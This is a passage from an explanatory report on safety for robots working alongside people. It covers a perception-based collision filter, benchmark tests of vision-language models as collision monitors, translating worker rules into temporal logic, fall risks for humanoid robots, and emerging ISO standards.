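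1. A separate network outlines the movable objects in the camera image. Software updates the position of an ellipsoid around each object.
2. The software adds up the attention on each object over several recent frames, adjusted for the object's size. The object with a clear lead is the target. If no object has a clear lead, all of them count as obstacles.
3. The barrier function changes the model's command as little as possible to keep the gripper away from every obstacle. If it finds no suitable command, the arm stops.

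The gripper has an ellipsoid too. For the gripper and one obstacle, the barrier function is

h = n·(c₁ − c₂) − r₁ − r₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the centres of the two ellipsoids, n is a direction from the obstacle towards the gripper, and r₁ and r₂ are how far each ellipsoid extends along that direction. If the centres are 20 centimetres apart and the ellipsoids extend 8 and 5 centimetres, h is 7 centimetres. The filter then limits how much of this gap the next step may use up.

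The mathematical guarantee covers only the current moment. If h is positive, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids, so they are not touching. To predict the next moment, the filter uses a straight-line approximation of how h changes and treats the obstacle as stationary during the step. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in a 50-millisecond step, which is more than the gap in the example. Park and colleagues therefore describe h as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

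The filter's protection depends on perception. The outlining network has to find every object, and each ellipsoid has to enclose its object. The software fixes each ellipsoid's shape at the start, which suits a rigid object such as a mug better than a person's arm, which bends. The attention head has to indicate the right target, because the filter stops protecting whichever object is identified as the target. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

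Park and colleagues tested KNOWS with simulated objects as obstacles. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated that position. The table shows the share of attempts with a collision, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, next to the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
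| Stationary, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced collisions by 44 percentage points compared with the fixed filter, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 26% to 56%. But these obstacles moved more slowly than the arm, and the arm still collided in more than a quarter of attempts. KNOWS therefore can't replace a shield that protects people, although it can protect objects such as crockery.

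The filter is also close to its time limit. Each step took 49.3 milliseconds on average, out of the 50 available, so slower steps probably overrun. The shield by Thumm and Althoff needed 0.5 milliseconds, partly because it received the person's position from a motion-tracking system and didn't have to process images.

### Can a vision-language model recognise a collision risk?

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can recognise knives and hot pans. To be a good safety monitor, it would also have to recognise when a robot is about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this ability with TouchSafeBench, a collection of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a person and a mobile robot share a home.

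They selected 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In the first, the model had to classify the robot as currently safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it had to predict whether a collision was about to happen. They tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one that Google trained specifically for robotics, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Newer models may do better.

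The score, macro-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the three answers and averages the results. A perfect model scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 33%. The best result was 56% for the first task and 51% for the second. A human expert who saw several camera views scored 74% and 75%.

Averaged over the models and types of input, the models recognised 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. They did better at predicting collisions with the person, at 57%. They also raised many false alarms. With all camera views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, in which the person was close but no collision followed, compared with 22% for the expert.

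The robotics model gave fewer false alarms but was no better overall. When it received only an overhead map of movements, it gave a warning in only 6% of near misses, but it also missed most collisions with the surroundings. A factory that chose a monitor solely for its low rate of false alarms could end up with one that rarely warns of anything.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking near a robot. The model had to decide whether the person and the robot were within a metre of each other, and it was right in 52% of 50 clips, about chance level. Its answers nearly always matched its distance estimates, but those estimates bore little relation to the measured distances. The model therefore fails mostly at perceiving distance, which a laser scanner measures directly.

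These results are a reason not to use such a model to measure separation, but they don't show whether it can recognise a knife. An engineer could combine both kinds of check so that the vision-language model can only add restrictions. The shield would enforce its limits on distance and energy whatever the model's output. If the model detected a hot drink, the robot would have to keep a larger distance. If the model missed the drink, the worker could be burned, but the guarantee against collisions would still hold.

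### Translating rules into temporal logic

Workers are unlikely to write formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to translate rules stated in ordinary words into temporal logic. The formulas use conditions that the robot's sensors can evaluate. Conventional software then checks each proposed plan against the formula and rejects any plan that breaks it. A vision-language-action model produces only a fraction of a second of motion at a time, so this check needs a separate planner that proposes whole sequences of steps. Without such a planner, the formula can only serve as a runtime monitor.

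Software can reject a translation that isn't a valid formula, but not a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Take the rule "Don't move over the bench until the worker has left it." In the table, "over" means the arm is over the bench, and "clear" means the worker is away from it. As before, *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true, or forever.

| Translation | The arm moves in while the worker is there and stays | The worker leaves, the arm moves in, and the worker returns |
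|---|---|---|
| ¬over W clear | rejects | accepts |
| G (over → clear) | rejects | rejects |
| G (clear → F over) | accepts | accepts |

The first two formulas are both reasonable readings of the sentence. They differ on whether the arm is permanently allowed to move in once the worker has left for the first time, which the sentence does not specify. The third formula is wrong because it requires the arm to move in after the worker leaves but does not forbid it to move in earlier. A checker could correctly prove that a dangerous plan satisfies the third formula, but the proof would not show that the plan obeys the worker's rule.

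The chance of a translation error also grows with the number of rules. If a language model translated 95% of rules correctly and its errors were independent, it would translate all ten rules for a job correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99% accuracy per rule, this would rise to about 90%. A guarantee based on translated rules can therefore be no more reliable than the translation, even if the check that follows is rigorous.

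One remedy is to show the worker example plans, like the two in the table, and ask which ones the robot should reject. Another is to limit the choice of formulas. SafeManip, a 2026 test for kitchen robots by Fan and colleagues, ties ready-made temporal-logic templates to each task. A language model that only chose a template and filled in the objects could not invent a faulty formula, though it could still choose badly.

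Translated rules should also supplement the fixed safety rules, never replace them. Every plan must then satisfy both sets, so a bad translation can't weaken the fixed rules. It can still contradict them, in which case no plan is acceptable and the robot has to stop.

### When stopping is not safe

The shield's proof relies on stopping as a last resort, which is dependable for an arm bolted to a bench. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors, sensors and software keep correcting its balance, so it may fall if someone cuts the power or its joints freeze mid-step.

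A simple model treats the robot as a mass balanced on top of a stick. If the centre of mass is at height z and a small distance x₀ to one side of the foot, and nothing corrects the balance, the distance grows as

x = x₀ · cosh(ωt), with ω = √(g/z),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, ω is 3.3 per second, and an offset of 2 centimetres grows to half a metre in about 1.2 seconds.

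In the same model, a walking robot can stop without taking another step only if its foot reaches at least v/ω ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed. At 1 metre per second, that distance is 30 centimetres. A robot whose foot reaches only 15 centimetres ahead must take another step and needs free floor space to do so.

A falling robot also releases far more energy than the contact limits allow. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, and the limit for a blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 joules. Only part of the energy would go into a person it hit, but even 1% would exceed the limit.

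Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how this problem affected Digit, the company's humanoid. An earlier version had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Agility then installed a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. This kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. Even so, Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

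In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects nearby people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models did so behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of safety near people. They are also only about 2% of the three million failure-free hours needed to support a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours.

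### What a new safe state would need

Sitting could replace standing still as the safe state, but only under several conditions:

- The robot must stay in the position without power, even if someone bumps into it.
- It must be able to reach the position from every state in which it is allowed to operate, including in mid-step and with a load in its hands.
- The movement into the position must not hit or clamp anyone.
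- The robot must still be able to reach the position after any single fault that the design has to tolerate, such as a lost connection or a failed sensor.

If a robot met these conditions, the shield's proof would need little change. In each cycle, the shield would check a movement that ends in sitting instead of one that ends in braking. But sitting down takes longer. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, compared with 0.4 metres in the 0.25 seconds the workcell's arm takes to stop. The robot would have to start sitting down while the person was still far away, or the designers would have to show that contact with it was gentle enough.

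Standing still under active control can be enough to protect an approaching person, but only while the robot's balance system works. If engineers can't rule out a balance failure, they have to keep people out of the area where the robot could land. Suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall and takes 1.5 seconds to hit the floor. A person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time, so the worst-case separation distance is 4.1 metres, which is too far for the robot to hand anyone a part.

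### The state of the standards

No published ISO safety standard deals with this problem for industrial robots. BSI, the British standards body, describes this gap in the proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which the responsible committee reviews and comments on. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication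 around mid-2028. Novanta, which takes part in the work, says that designing safety systems for machines that can lose their balance is still a challenge for the group. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, and a second part on complete applications is to follow.

ISO 18646-5, a draft standard on the walking performance of legged service robots, reached its final stage in May 2026, but ISO states that it is not for verifying safety requirements. ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* describes a proposed test of whether a legged robot stays upright when disturbed. Such a test could support the assumption that a robot rarely falls, but it would not establish what the robot should do when its balance system fails. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports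 that in August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out or limit their access. A humanoid that works in a home or serves customers in a shop will need other rules.
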